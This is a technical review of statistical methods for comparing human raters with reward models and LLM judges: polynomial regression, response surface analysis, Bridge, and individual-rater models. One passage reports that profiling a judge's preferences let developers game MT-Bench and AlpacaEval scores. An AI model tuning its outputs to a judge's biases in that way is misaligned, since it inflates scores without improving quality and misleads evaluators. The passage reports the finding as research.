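This is a quadratic polynomial regression. Using a squared gap as the predictor imposes four constraints on it: b1 = 0, b2 = 0, b3 = b5 and b4 = −2b3. Edwards and Parry proposed the equation in 1993 as an alternative to difference scores in research on congruence, the psychologists' term for a match between two things, such as a job and what a worker wants from it.

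To test the constraints, researchers fit both equations and compare R², the share of the outcome's variance that each explains. The gap equation has four fewer coefficients, so with n responses the test statistic is

F = [(R² of full equation − R² of gap equation) / 4] / [(1 − R² of full equation) / (n − 6)].

With 300 responses, an R² of 0.20 for the full equation and 0.15 for the gap equation give an F of 4.6. If the constraints held, F would exceed about 2.4 only 5% of the time, so the researchers should reject the constraints and interpret the separate coefficients instead.

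An absolute gap has a bend where the two scores are equal, so its equation needs an extra variable, W, which is 1 if the model's score is below the raters' and 0 if it is above. Edwards rewrites |M − H| as (1 − 2W)(M − H), multiplies this out and again tests the constraints on the coefficients. Researchers can test whether the slopes differ on the two sides of the bend, but because they set W before the analysis, they have to assume that the bend is where the scores are equal. Later work has mostly used the quadratic equation for this reason.

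### Reports by mothers and adolescents

A search found no studies that apply polynomial regression to model and human preference scores, so the evidence on how well the gap between two raters' scores works as a predictor comes from other fields. In *Testing Informant Discrepancies as Predictors of Early Adolescent Psychopathology*, Laird and De Los Reyes (2012) studied whether disagreement between mothers and their children predicts the children's problems, a question with the same structure.

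In 218 families, the mother and her child, aged about 11, separately reported on five subjects, including conflict between them and how often the child broke rules. The children also reported their own antisocial behaviour and depression. For each subject and outcome, Laird and De Los Reyes tested the constraints that a signed gap and a squared gap each place on the regression coefficients, 20 tests in all. The constraints significantly worsened the fit in 16 tests. In the other four, they were not rejected, but only because none of the constrained coefficients differed significantly from zero.

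A good fit is therefore not enough to justify a gap score. Laird and De Los Reyes also required that the full equation explain a significant share of the variation in the outcome, that the coefficients follow the expected pattern, and that more complex terms, such as cubes, not improve the fit. None of the 20 analyses met all four conditions.

The correlations with antisocial behaviour show how the gaps came to mislead. The gap is the adolescent's report minus the mother's.

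| Subject | Mother's report | Adolescent's report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Conflict | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Mother's knowledge of activities | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.28 |

For rule-breaking, the gap's correlation of 0.37 with antisocial behaviour follows entirely from the adolescent's report having the stronger correlation and the larger spread. It seems to mean that children are more antisocial when their mothers underestimate their rule-breaking, but more rule-breaking in the mother's report also went with more antisocial behaviour. The opposite error occurs for conflict, where the gap had almost no correlation with antisocial behaviour even though both reports predicted it.

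The adolescents' reports had an advantage because the same adolescents also reported the outcomes. Something similar could happen with language models if the people who rate the responses also report how satisfied they are. Their ratings would then predict satisfaction better than the model's scores do, partly because the ratings and the satisfaction reports come from the same people.

Laird and De Los Reyes found evidence that disagreement matters. They tested 18 interaction terms, which show whether the effect of one report depends on the other. Five were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. Depression was highest when adolescents reported a lot of rule-breaking and their mothers reported little, but antisocial behaviour was highest when both reported a lot.

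An interaction between two reports is not conclusive evidence that disagreement between them has an effect. Adolescents' reports of conflict were more strongly associated with depression when their mothers reported little conflict (a slope of 0.36) than when they reported a lot (0.17). One explanation is that either report alone is a sufficient warning sign, so a second one adds less. This would produce an interaction even if the closeness of the two reports had no effect.

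### Reading the response surface

The six coefficients are hard to interpret one at a time, so response surface analysis plots the predicted outcome as the height of a surface over a plane, with H on one axis and M on the other. Box and Wilson introduced the approach in 1951 to find the best conditions for chemical processes, according to The Change Lab's *Foundations of Response Surface Analysis for Congruence Hypothesis* (2025), a Stanford tutorial.

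Researchers first subtract the midpoint of the scale from both scores, so that a 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 becomes 2. They then examine the surface above two lines on the floor of the plot: the line of agreement, M = H, where the scores are equal, and the line of disagreement, M = −H, where they are equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. Substituting M = H or M = −H into the full equation gives the surface's slope at the midpoint along that line and its curvature, which is the coefficient on the squared term.

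The table shows what these features should be if agreement alone improves an outcome, along with two published examples. The first covers the job satisfaction of 358 job seekers, and the second covers one person's happiness in 866 social interactions. The sizes of their coefficients can't be compared because the two studies used different scales.

| Feature | Formula | If only agreement matters | Job satisfaction | Happiness |
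|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope along agreement | b1 + b2 | 0 | 0.196 | −0.142 |
| Curvature along agreement | b3 + b4 + b5 | 0 | 0.052 | −0.008 |
| Slope along disagreement | b1 − b2 | 0 | 0.432 | −0.016 |
| Curvature along disagreement | b3 − b4 + b5 | negative | −0.546 | −0.009 |
| Difference between squared terms | b3 − b5 | 0 | −0.043 | 0.000 |

Negative curvature along the line of disagreement means that the outcome eventually falls as the scores move apart in either direction. This feature most resembles an effect of agreement, but is not enough to show one. The outcome must also peak where the scores are equal, so the slope along the line of disagreement and the difference between the coefficients on the squared terms should both be zero.

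In the first example, from Edwards, job seekers reported how much variety a job offered, how much they wanted and how satisfied they were with the job. Satisfaction depended on the match between the amounts offered and wanted. According to the fitted equation, the most satisfying amount of variety rose by 1.03 points for each extra point people wanted. For someone who wanted an amount at the midpoint of the scale, though, satisfaction peaked when the job offered about 1.1 points more than that.

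A squared gap would also have hidden the difference between too much variety and too little. Predicted satisfaction was 5.51 when a job offered variety one point above the midpoint to someone who wanted one point below it, and 4.65 when the two amounts were reversed. The squared gap is 4 in both cases. Among perfect matches, where the squared gap is always 0, people were more satisfied when they wanted and got a lot of variety than when they wanted and got little.

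### Broad and strict tests of agreement

The Change Lab distinguishes a broad test of congruence from a strict one. The broad test uses only the last three rows of the table. It checks whether, among pairs of scores with the same average, the outcome is best when the two scores are equal. The outcome may also depend on the average. The strict test also requires the surface to be flat along the line of agreement. Together, its conditions are the four constraints of a squared gap plus the requirement that larger gaps make the outcome worse.

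In the happiness example, the person rated how dominant they and the other person had been in each interaction, from 0 to 100. The results passed the broad test, and the tutorial concludes that the person was happier when the two ratings were more similar. But the results failed the strict test. Predicted happiness was 84.3 when both ratings were 50, the midpoint, and 56.9 when both were 100. Ratings of 80 and 70 gave a prediction of 75.3, so predicted happiness could be higher for an unequal pair than for an equal one.

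The evidence for even the broad claim is weak. The interaction coefficient, b4, was 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.002. If only agreement mattered, b4 would be −2b3, or 0.008, which is well outside the interval. When b4 is zero, the best value of one rating doesn't depend on the other. The person seems to have been happiest when both people were moderately dominant, regardless of how closely they matched. This pattern passes the broad test because two equal ratings, taken together, are closer to the middle than one high and one low rating with the same average.

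One version of the broad test also checks the direction of the ridge, the line along which the surface falls most slowly. The ridge should run along the line of agreement, which has a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 2.40, with a standard error of 17.7. The result passed because the estimate was not significantly different from 1, but it was not significantly different from 0 or −1 either. The estimate was so imprecise because the surface was a round dome, which has no ridge.

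The tutorial then used the absolute gap to predict happiness. The coefficient was −0.10 (p < 0.001), which seemed to confirm the effect of similarity, but the software's test rejected the constraints (p < 0.001).

Equivalence testing guards against results that pass because the estimates are imprecise. It requires the confidence interval for a coefficient to lie entirely within a small range around the expected value, so an estimate with a standard error of 17.7 would fail. Humberg, Schönbrodt and Nestler have built it into response surface analysis in a paper listed as in press on the University of Münster's page *Dr. Sarah Humberg*.

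### Which direction of disagreement matters

A developer may care whether a reward model overrates or underrates responses. For example, a model that overrates bad responses could teach an assistant to write more of them. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test*, defend a test for signed gaps that they developed to study whether people who overestimate their own abilities are happier. The test requires both scores to have an effect, in opposite directions. To show that overrating reduces satisfaction, M would need a negative coefficient and H a positive one. The coefficients can differ in size, so the test is less restrictive than the constraint in a gap regression.

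Researchers can combine the two conditions by calculating

|b1 − b2| − |b1 + b2|,

which is positive only if the coefficients have opposite signs. Coefficients of 0.5 and −0.3 give 0.6, while 0.5 and 0.3 give −0.6. In the earlier example, where satisfaction depended only on the raters' score, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0 and the result is 0. The test correctly finds no effect of the gap, although the gap regression had a coefficient of −0.25.

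Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf objected in 2017 that the method confuses the effect of a high opinion of oneself with the effect of an inflated one. Humberg and colleagues replied that Krueger's team had considered only the difference between the coefficients, b1 − b2, which can be large even when both are positive. Their reply is convincing because the second condition excludes that case.

In 2021, Fiedler raised another objection, about suppressor effects, in which a variable improves a prediction mainly by removing irrelevant variation from another variable. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues reject this criticism too in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis*. Still, a result can pass the test even when disagreement isn't the cause. Suppose raters' scores reflect quality plus a liking for long responses, the model's scores reflect only length, and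 users care only about quality. Subtracting M from H removes the effect of length and leaves quality, so H gets a positive coefficient and M a negative one. The gap predicts satisfaction, but bringing the model's scores closer to the raters' would not make users happier with the same responses.

Humberg, Nestler and Back (2019), in *Response Surface Analysis in Personality and Social Psychology*, warn that no single feature of the surface can establish an effect of agreement. They add that when there is such an effect, the usual quadratic analysis cannot show which direction of mismatch is worse, because a quadratic curve is symmetrical around its peak. If the outcome peaks where the scores are equal, the equation predicts the same drop in the outcome whether the model overrates or underrates a response by a given amount. Humberg, Schönbrodt and colleagues, in *Cubic response surface analysis*,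 add cubic terms to test for asymmetry and for effects of agreement that depend on the level of the scores.

### Scales, sample sizes and noise

Polynomial regression, like a gap score, needs the reward model's and raters' scores on a common scale, so the model's raw scores must first be converted using a fitted link. Both scores must also vary across the observations. If a developer tests ten reward models on the same responses, the raters' average is the same for all ten, so a regression with one row per model cannot estimate its effect. The developer could still check whether models with higher pairwise accuracy produce better assistants.

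The method can require very large samples, especially for good models. When H and M are highly correlated, few responses lie far from the line of agreement, so the data contain little information about the effects of disagreement. If both scores are normally distributed with equal spread, raising their correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the variation in the squared gap to a quarter. Estimating the curvature along the line of disagreement with the same precision then takes 16 times as many responses, for example 4,800 instead of 300. The University of Münster's *Power-based sample size justification for tests of congruence hypotheses*, a project that began in October 2026, calls the lack of proper sample size justification a key limitation of current studies.

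Noise in the predictors also biases the coefficients. In the earlier example, satisfaction is 0.5 times the raters' score. Suppose it is instead 0.5 times their true average, which the recorded scores measure with a reliability of 0.70. If the recorded scores correlate at 0.6 with the model's and have the same variance, the regression gives H a coefficient of 0.27 and M a coefficient of 0.14. The model's score appears to matter because it contains information about the true average that the noisy ratings lack. The same bias can hide a real effect of the gap, since true coefficients of 0.5 and −0.2 would become 0.27 and −0.06.

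Measurement error affects squared terms more. If a normally distributed score has a reliability of 0.70, the square of its distance from the average has a reliability of only 0.49. When the raters' scores are noisier than the model's, b3 therefore shrinks more than b5, and the two estimates can differ even if the outcome depends only on agreement. More raters per response would reduce both problems.

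*Further insight and additional inference methods for polynomial regression* reports that complexity has been another common objection. A gap regression has one coefficient to interpret, while the full equation has five, plus the combinations in the table. But a researcher can start with only H and M, each with its own coefficient, which is enough to expose the false effect of −0.25.

Polynomial regression needs an outcome to predict, so it does not apply to a study that only measures how closely a model's preferences match the raters'. Such a study has an H and an M for each response but no Z.

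## Modelling the human side and the model side separately

Such a study can still model the two scores separately by predicting each from features of the responses. SEAL did this for reward models but not for raters. Once the responses have feature labels, fitting the same regression to the raters' scores takes almost no extra work and gives a second set of weights.

### Regressing the gap or regressing each score

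Researchers sometimes try to explain a gap by regressing it on features, for instance to test whether a model overrates long responses. In least-squares regression, each coefficient is a sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by a number that depends only on the features. Subtracting the scores before the regression therefore gives the same result as subtracting the coefficients after it:

gap's coefficient = model's coefficient − raters' coefficient.

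This is exact for every feature, provided both regressions use the same responses and features. Suppose responses 2 and 4 in the running example are long and the other two are short. Raters gave the long responses 4 and 6 and the short ones 3 and 5, so their coefficient on length is 1. Model B gave the long responses 3 and 5 and the short ones 4 and 6, so its coefficient is −1. Regressing the gap on length gives −2, which is the model's coefficient minus the raters'.

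Subtracting the raters' coefficient from the model's hides what each side prefers. A gap of 0.3 on length could come from raters at 0.5 and a model at 0.8, which both favour long responses, or from raters at −0.1 and a model at 0.2, which disagree about whether length is good or bad. If a developer then trains the model to ignore length, the size of the gap grows to 0.5 in the first case and falls to 0.1 in the second. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, where they argue that corrections should be relative to human preferences. Fitting separate regressions for the raters and the model distinguishes the two cases.

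The gap regression is still a convenient test of whether the two coefficients are equal, because its standard error allows for errors that the two sides share. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.10 and their errors correlate at 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of 0.10. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.14. A study can therefore report all three coefficients.

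This identity does not hold for absolute or squared gaps. Model B's score differs from the raters' by exactly 1 on every response, so regressing its absolute gap on length gives a coefficient of 0, even though the model reverses the raters' preference for long responses.

The identity also requires rewards and ratings to be on the same scale. Doubling every reward doubles the model's coefficients but leaves the raters' unchanged. Random noise in the ratings is less of a problem, because it makes the raters' coefficients less precise without shifting them on average, although noise in choices can shift them.

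### Noise in choice data

Suppose a rater compares two responses by weighing the differences in their features, with some random error:

degree of preference = w_1 × x_1 + w_2 × x_2 + s × error.

Here x_1 and x_2 are the differences in helpfulness and length, w_1 and w_2 are the rater's weights, and s is the size of the noise. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the rater picks the first response with probability

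sigmoid[(w_1 / s) × x_1 + (w_2 / s) × x_2].

A logistic regression on choices can therefore estimate only weights divided by noise. Suppose raters and a model both have weights of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for length, but the noise s is 2 for the raters and 0.5 for the model. The raters' coefficients are then (1, 0.5) and the model's are (4, 2). Both would give up one unit of helpfulness for two units of length, but the model applies this trade-off more consistently. When two responses differ only by one unit of helpfulness, the model picks the better one 98% of the time and the raters do so 73% of the time. The difference between the coefficients, (3, 1.5), comes entirely from the noise, though it could be mistaken for the model overvaluing both features.

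Noise here means everything the listed features leave out, including lapses of attention, unlisted features and disagreement among raters. Suppose half the raters have a coefficient of 4 on helpfulness and the other half ignore it. Together, they pick the more helpful response 74% of the time, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.05, well below the average of 2. Pooled human coefficients therefore tend to look weak compared with those of a single consistent model.

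One remedy is to compare ratios of coefficients. Helpfulness counts twice as much as length on both sides, whatever the noise. But ratios become unstable when the coefficient in the denominator is small. If the raters' coefficient on length is 0.5, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.9, and their coefficient on helpfulness is 1, the ratio of helpfulness to length could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.

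Researchers can also rank the features by coefficient, just as studies of conflicting principles rank priorities. Dividing all the coefficients by the same noise scale doesn't change their order, but ranking discards their relative strength.

A third remedy is to estimate the difference in noise. Researchers fit the raters' and the model's choices together, using one shared set of weights and a multiplier that scales them for the model. In the example, the multiplier would be 4, and the joint fit would be as good as two separate fits. If separate weights fit significantly better, the raters and the model make different trade-offs. The multiplier is then hard to define, because researchers must first decide which weights the two share.

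*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) models the log-odds that each language-model judge in a panel assigns to one of two answers. Each judge has a sensitivity to the panel's consensus and a separate variance for its remaining noise. A single human choice contains less information than log-odds, so it can reveal only the ratio of sensitivity to noise.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of the two sides, used annotated real conversations to study the preferences of people and 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured responses that supported their own views and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. Advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo put more emphasis on correctness, clarity and harmlessness. Noise in people's choices could explain why they appeared less sensitive to errors, but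 not why they disliked admitted limits. Models of similar size had similar preferences, and alignment training changed them little.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* also showed that a profile of a judge's preferences can help developers game an evaluation. Matching a model's responses to those preferences raised its scores, and adding the properties the judge liked least lowered them. The changes reached 0.59 points on MT-Bench (scored from 1 to 10) and 31.94 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 (scored from 0 to 100).

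### How Bridge connects the two sides

Maia Polo and colleagues developed Bridge, a statistical framework that models both sides and the differences between them. It assumes that every response has an unobserved human score, Z_h, and a corresponding score for the language model acting as judge, Z_m. Each side turns its latent score into a rating with its own cutoffs:

P(human rating ≤ k) = sigmoid(α_k − Z_h)

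P(model rating ≤ k) = sigmoid(η_k − Z_m).

A further equation links the two latent scores:

Z_m = β × Z_h + γ_1 × x_1 + γ_2 × x_2 + …

The separate cutoffs account for differences in severity and in how each side uses the rating scale, and the multiplier β accounts for differences in spread and noise. The remaining differences appear in γ, which is positive for features that the model favours more than people do and negative for those it favours less. In the earlier example, with coefficients of (1, 0.5) and (4, 2), β is 4 and both γs are zero, so Bridge does not mistake a difference in noise for a difference in preferences. For choices between two responses, the possible "ratings" are a win for response A, a tie and a win for response B, and the latent scores and features are differences between the responses.

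Nobody observes Z_h, so researchers can't fit the linking equation directly. Bridge gets around this in three steps:

1. Obtain the probability that the model gives to each rating. For the GPT judges, the researchers read the probabilities of the rating tokens. For the others, they sampled 50 answers with written reasoning and counted the ratings.
2. Convert these probabilities into Z_m and the model's cutoffs. With only two possible ratings, Z_m is the log-odds, so an 80% chance of the higher rating gives ln 4, or 1.39. With more ratings, a numerical search finds the scores and cutoffs that best reproduce the probabilities.
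3. Fit an ordinal logistic regression to the human ratings, with Z_m and the features as predictors. Rearranging the linking equation shows that the coefficient on Z_m is 1/β and the coefficient on each feature is −γ/β.

If the coefficients are 0.5 on Z_m and 0.4 on length, β is 2 and γ is −0.8. This means that among responses the model scored equally, people rated the longer ones higher. To test whether γ could be zero, researchers divide the estimate by its standard error, compare the result with a normal distribution, and adjust the p-values for the number of features tested.

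Although Bridge corrects for noise, γ is still a difference, equal to the model's weight on a feature minus β times people's weight. With β at 2, a γ of −0.8 for length could mean that people's weight is 0.5 and the model's is 0.2, or that people's is 0.1 and the model's is −0.6. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* reports only γ, but researchers could get the model's weight by regressing Z_m on the same features, and then calculate people's.

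### Bridge's results for six judges

Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to two datasets. BigGen Bench has human ratings from 1 to 5 for 2,780 responses, and the sample from Chatbot Arena has users' choices between two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The researchers began with 47 features, some counted automatically and some scored by a language model. They merged closely correlated features, which left 31 for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena, and scaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

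After adjustment for multiple tests, 11 features were significant for at least one judge on BigGen Bench, but only three were on Chatbot Arena. The table shows γ for the features that were significant for all six judges.

| Judge | Length, BigGen | Positive sentiment, BigGen | Length, Arena | Creativity, Arena | Bold text, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
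| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −0.15 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −0.18 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −0.21 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.78 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −0.31 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the judges favoured long responses less than people did. This is surprising, because developers often correct automatic evaluations for a supposed bias towards length. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the earlier evidence of this bias came from comparing whole systems, whereas Bridge compares individual responses. They also found that people on Chatbot Arena rewarded creative, engaging responses more than the judges did. This difference did not appear on BigGen Bench, perhaps because many Chatbot Arena users are playing with the models. None of the differences was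 significant on technical prompts, but splitting the data had also made the sample smaller.

With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge also predicted human ratings better than the judges' raw probabilities did, as measured by accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy (the average of −ln of the probability given to the actual rating). Most of this improvement came from β and the human cutoffs, without any features. Much of the difference between these judges and people was therefore in how they used the scale.

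### Unlisted preferences can look like feature effects

The linking equation assumes that the model's latent score contains only the human score and the listed features. Real judges also have other preferences, which can bias γ. Suppose people's latent score is the sum of length and other quality, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. A model weights both exactly as people do, but its score also includes preferences that no listed feature captures, again with a variance of 1. These make its score a noisy measure of other quality, so the regression in step 3 gives Z_m only half the coefficient it should have and the other half to length. Because the two coefficients are equal, γ comes out at about −1, although the true value is 0.

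This bias makes a model seem to undervalue whatever people value and overvalue whatever they dislike. It grows with the variance of the unlisted preferences. For each judge, the estimate equals the true γ minus a constant times people's weight on the feature. If the true γs were all zero, the estimates for any two features would therefore be in the same ratio for every judge. The Chatbot Arena results look somewhat like this, since the estimates for length vary almost fourfold between judges, but each is 1.5 to 1.7 times the same judge's estimate for creativity. Real differences could also produce this pattern if some judges' latent scores covered a wider range, because γ is in the units of those scores. Either way, the table doesn't show that GPT-4.1-nano undervalues length four times as much as GPT-4.1, and the negative sign may be partly due to the bias.

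Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that omitted features can distort the estimates. They simulated a wrongly specified model by adding a squared term built from the listed features, and γ stayed nearly unchanged unless the distortion was extreme. The simulation didn't include preferences for unlisted features.

Bridge was also tested on deliberately introduced biases, with ratings from GPT-4o-mini in place of human ones. Subtracting a formatting feature from the judge's latent scores lowered the estimate for that feature by exactly 1, as it should, but this follows from the algebra of step 3, so the test could hardly fail. Telling the judge to mark down a feature was a harder test. When the judge was told to penalise lists, the estimate for lists was −5.66. When it was told to penalise headers, the estimate was −1.01 for headers, with a standard error of 0.71, and −3.06 for lists. The judge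 may have treated the second instruction as a general objection to formatting, in which case Bridge detected a real change but not the intended one.

### Curves for human and model reviewers

Bridge gives each feature a single weight, whereas Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that raising one criterion while holding the others fixed never lowers the overall score. They used this assumption to compare human and machine reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Each review rated soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, then gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Human reviewers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each produced about 27,800 reviews.

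For each source, Kitch and Shah fitted a separate function that predicts the overall score from the three criteria. With three criteria and four levels, the function has 64 possible inputs. Fitting minimises

average squared error + λ × average squared distance from the best-fitting linear function,

subject to the rule that the function never falls when a criterion rises. If λ is 0, the function can take any shape that obeys the rule. If λ is infinite, the function is linear. The method tries 20 values, keeps the one that predicts held-out reviews best, then refits the function on all the data.

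The distance between a model and people is the average squared difference between their functions, weighted by how often human reviewers gave each combination of criterion scores. Inconsistency is the average squared error of the best non-decreasing function for one source, so it measures how much overall scores vary among reviews with the same criterion scores.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Human reviewers |
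|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human function | 0.97 | 5.16 | – |
| Inconsistency | 0.32 | 1.14 | 1.25 |

Both measures are in squared points, so their square roots give typical differences in points. GPT-4o's function typically differed from the human one by about 1 point, and Llama's by about 2.3 points. GPT-4o's overall scores typically differed from its own function by 0.6 points, while Llama's and people's scores each differed from theirs by 1.1. Part of the human figure reflects disagreement among reviewers, since many people with different priorities wrote the human reviews, while a single model wrote each set of machine reviews.

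The distance is a mean squared gap, so it has the same weakness as other gap scores. If Llama followed the same rule as people but added 2.27 points to every overall score, its distance would also be 5.16. The fitted functions can show whether a model follows a different rule or only adds a constant. Kitch and Shah plotted the overall score against one criterion at a time, holding the other two at 2 or at 3. For presentation, the human curves were close to straight lines. With the other criteria at 2, GPT-4o's curve flattened as presentation improved, but with them at 3 it became steeper. Good presentation therefore did little for a weak paper but helped a stronger one more. A single weight for presentation would average these two patterns.

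People's judgements can also depend on combinations of criteria. In the 75,859 human reviews for ICLR 2026, an extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 points to the overall score when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, and about 1.2 points when they scored 3 or 4.

Fitting a linear model to a rule like this can even reverse the relative importance of two criteria, as Kitch and Shah prove in general. Suppose, for example, that reviewers accept a paper only if it is both novel and feasible, so the two criteria matter equally. Among 60 papers, 10 are neither, 30 are only novel, 10 are only feasible and 10 are both. A linear regression gives novelty a weight of 0.4 and feasibility a weight of 0.6, because reviewers rejected 30 novel papers but only 10 feasible ones. If a model followed the same rule but judged a different mix of papers, its weights would differ from the reviewers' and the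 comparison would show a disagreement that didn't exist.

Each source rated the criteria itself, so GPT-4o and a human reviewer could combine criterion scores by the same rule but disagree about whether a paper was sound. The distance measures only the difference between their rules, so it could be zero even if they reached different verdicts on every paper.

### When a model uses few score levels

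GPT-4o used only part of the range for the criteria, so the method has to fill in combinations that never occurred in the reviews, which affects both measures. Unless the fitted function is linear, the method uses the midpoint of the values the rule allows. If all the combinations below a missing one score at most 5 and all those above it score at least 8, the method fills in 6.5, though the true value could be anywhere between 5 and 8. If a missing combination is higher on every criterion than any that occurred, it gets the highest fitted value, so the function is flat beyond that point.

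Kitch and Shah left unseen scores out of the plotted curves and cautioned that GPT-4o's limited range makes the curves' shape uncertain. But the distance is an average over the combinations that people used, including any that GPT-4o never used, so part of GPT-4o's distance of 0.97 may come from filled-in values. One could check this by recalculating the distance over only the combinations that both people and GPT-4o used often, and reporting what share of human reviews those combinations cover.

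A narrow range of scores can also make a model look consistent. A model that gave every paper a 6 would have an inconsistency of 0. Dividing inconsistency by the variance of a source's overall scores would give the share of that variance the criteria leave unexplained, and would make GPT-4o's 0.32 easier to compare with people's 1.25.

### Distances between people in EigenBench

A model's distance from people is easier to interpret when people's distances from one another are known. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) used such a baseline to validate a method in which language models judge one another against a written list of values. Seven people compared responses from eight language models on eight criteria for kindness, each making around 400 comparisons across about 50 scenarios.

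The researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model, extended to allow ties, to the judgements of each person and each language model. They converted each fit into eight shares that add up to 1. Each share represents how often that judge would pick a given model's response as the best of the eight. The distance between two judges is the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, and ranges from 0 to 2.

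The average distance was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between people and models. Chang and colleagues conclude that the models approximate human judgements about as well as people approximate one another. But the first average covers all 49 pairings of the seven people, including seven that compare a person with themselves and so have a distance of zero. Without these, the average distance between people is 0.366, so the models were closer to people than people were to each other.

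This doesn't necessarily make the models better representatives of human opinion. Fifty scenarios provide fewer than two for each of the 28 possible pairs of models, so each person's shares contain a lot of sampling error. The distance between two people includes this error from both of them, while the distance between a person and a model includes it only from the person, plus the model's own error, which can be smaller because a model can judge many more scenarios. As with pairwise accuracy, a model can also be closer to most people just by being near the middle of their opinions. A fairer baseline would fit the models to equally small samples, or compare each judge with the average of the other people.

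Chang and colleagues also fitted people and models together. Each response-writing model j has a vector v_j that describes its behaviour, and each judge i has a "lens" u_i that gives the judge's weight on each dimension. The strength of judge i's preference for model j depends on

u_i · v_j = u_i1 × v_j1 + u_i2 × v_j2 + …

With only one dimension and positive weights, all judges rank the models in the same order and differ only in the strength of their preferences, which the noise scale already captures. With more dimensions, judges can value different things. In a separate test with 37 language models as judges and no people, adding dimensions improved predictions of held-out judgements up to about 30 dimensions. Noise alone could not explain the differences between those judges.

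People declared ties much more often than the models did, and their lenses varied so much that the average was close to zero. This could be mistaken for indifference even if each person had definite preferences, which is one reason to model raters individually.

### Models of individual raters

The simplest model of an individual rater adjusts only the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices and fits a line for each rater j:

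rating = slope_j × reward + offset_j + error.

A generous rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses the ends of the scale has a steep slope. With few ratings per person, separate regressions are noisy, so *PEBS* pulls each estimate towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose a rater's estimated slope is 10, the average slope is 6, τ² is 4 and V is 12. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of 0.25, so the final slope is 7. As the rater provides more ratings, V shrinks and the slope moves towards the rater's own estimate.

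Raj tested this on 1,394 raters from PRISM, whose ratings run from 0 to 100. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out ratings and how much it differs from the error with one line for everyone.

| Method | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate regression for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines pulled towards the average | 23.33 | −8.6% |

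Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope cannot change the order of two responses. *PEBS* therefore corrects only for differences in the level and spread of raters' scores. In Cronbach's terms, it captures which raters are generous, but not which rater likes which response. Much of the improvement came from the offsets and remained even when the rewards contained no real information.

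Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual raters. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was significantly related to the fitted lines after correction for multiple tests, and it explained just 1.8% of the variance in the offsets.

Researchers could capture differences in taste by giving each rater their own feature weights and pulling these towards the average in the same way. This requires many judgements from each rater, on responses that differ in the relevant features. The weights could show, for example, that half the raters prefer long responses and half prefer short ones, which an average would hide.

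### The cost of separate models

When raters have already scored the responses, two linear regressions need no more data than one gap regression, but richer models need more. With half of its data, Bridge found only 60% of the differences it had found with the full data on BigGen Bench, and 46% on Chatbot Arena. For the functions that *Learning What Evaluators Value* fits, halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many reviews with three criteria and 64 times as many with six, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The method is therefore impractical for a list of 19 features like SEAL's.

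*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Bradley-Terry models to people's choices and to those of 21 language models acting as judges. Human choices alone may not give finite scores, because a system that wins every comparison in a small sample has an infinite best-fitting score. With 20 systems on Chatbot Arena, the scores based on human choices were finite in every random split of the data only with at least 800 human comparisons.

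*DIAL* reduces the number of human comparisons needed by assuming that people's scores are a multiple of the judges' consensus. Researchers then estimate one number from the human data instead of 19, and in theory they need about a nineteenth of the comparisons for the same precision. If the assumption is wrong, collecting more human data doesn't remove the error, so Cai and colleagues also offer a version that gives human choices more influence when the consensus fits them poorly. Using the judges' consensus this way helps to rank systems when there are few human labels, but it is unsuitable for measuring agreement because it assumes part of what the study is meant to test.

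Researchers must also choose the form of each model. A linear regression can misrepresent a rule that depends on combinations of criteria, while a more flexible model can overfit. The choice matters less for prediction than for explanation. In data on hotel ratings, Kitch and Shah predicted overall scores only 8% to 12% better with their method than with linear regression, but they estimated that it reduced the error in the function relating criteria to overall scores by 54% to 69%. Someone who only wants predicted ratings could reasonably use the linear model.

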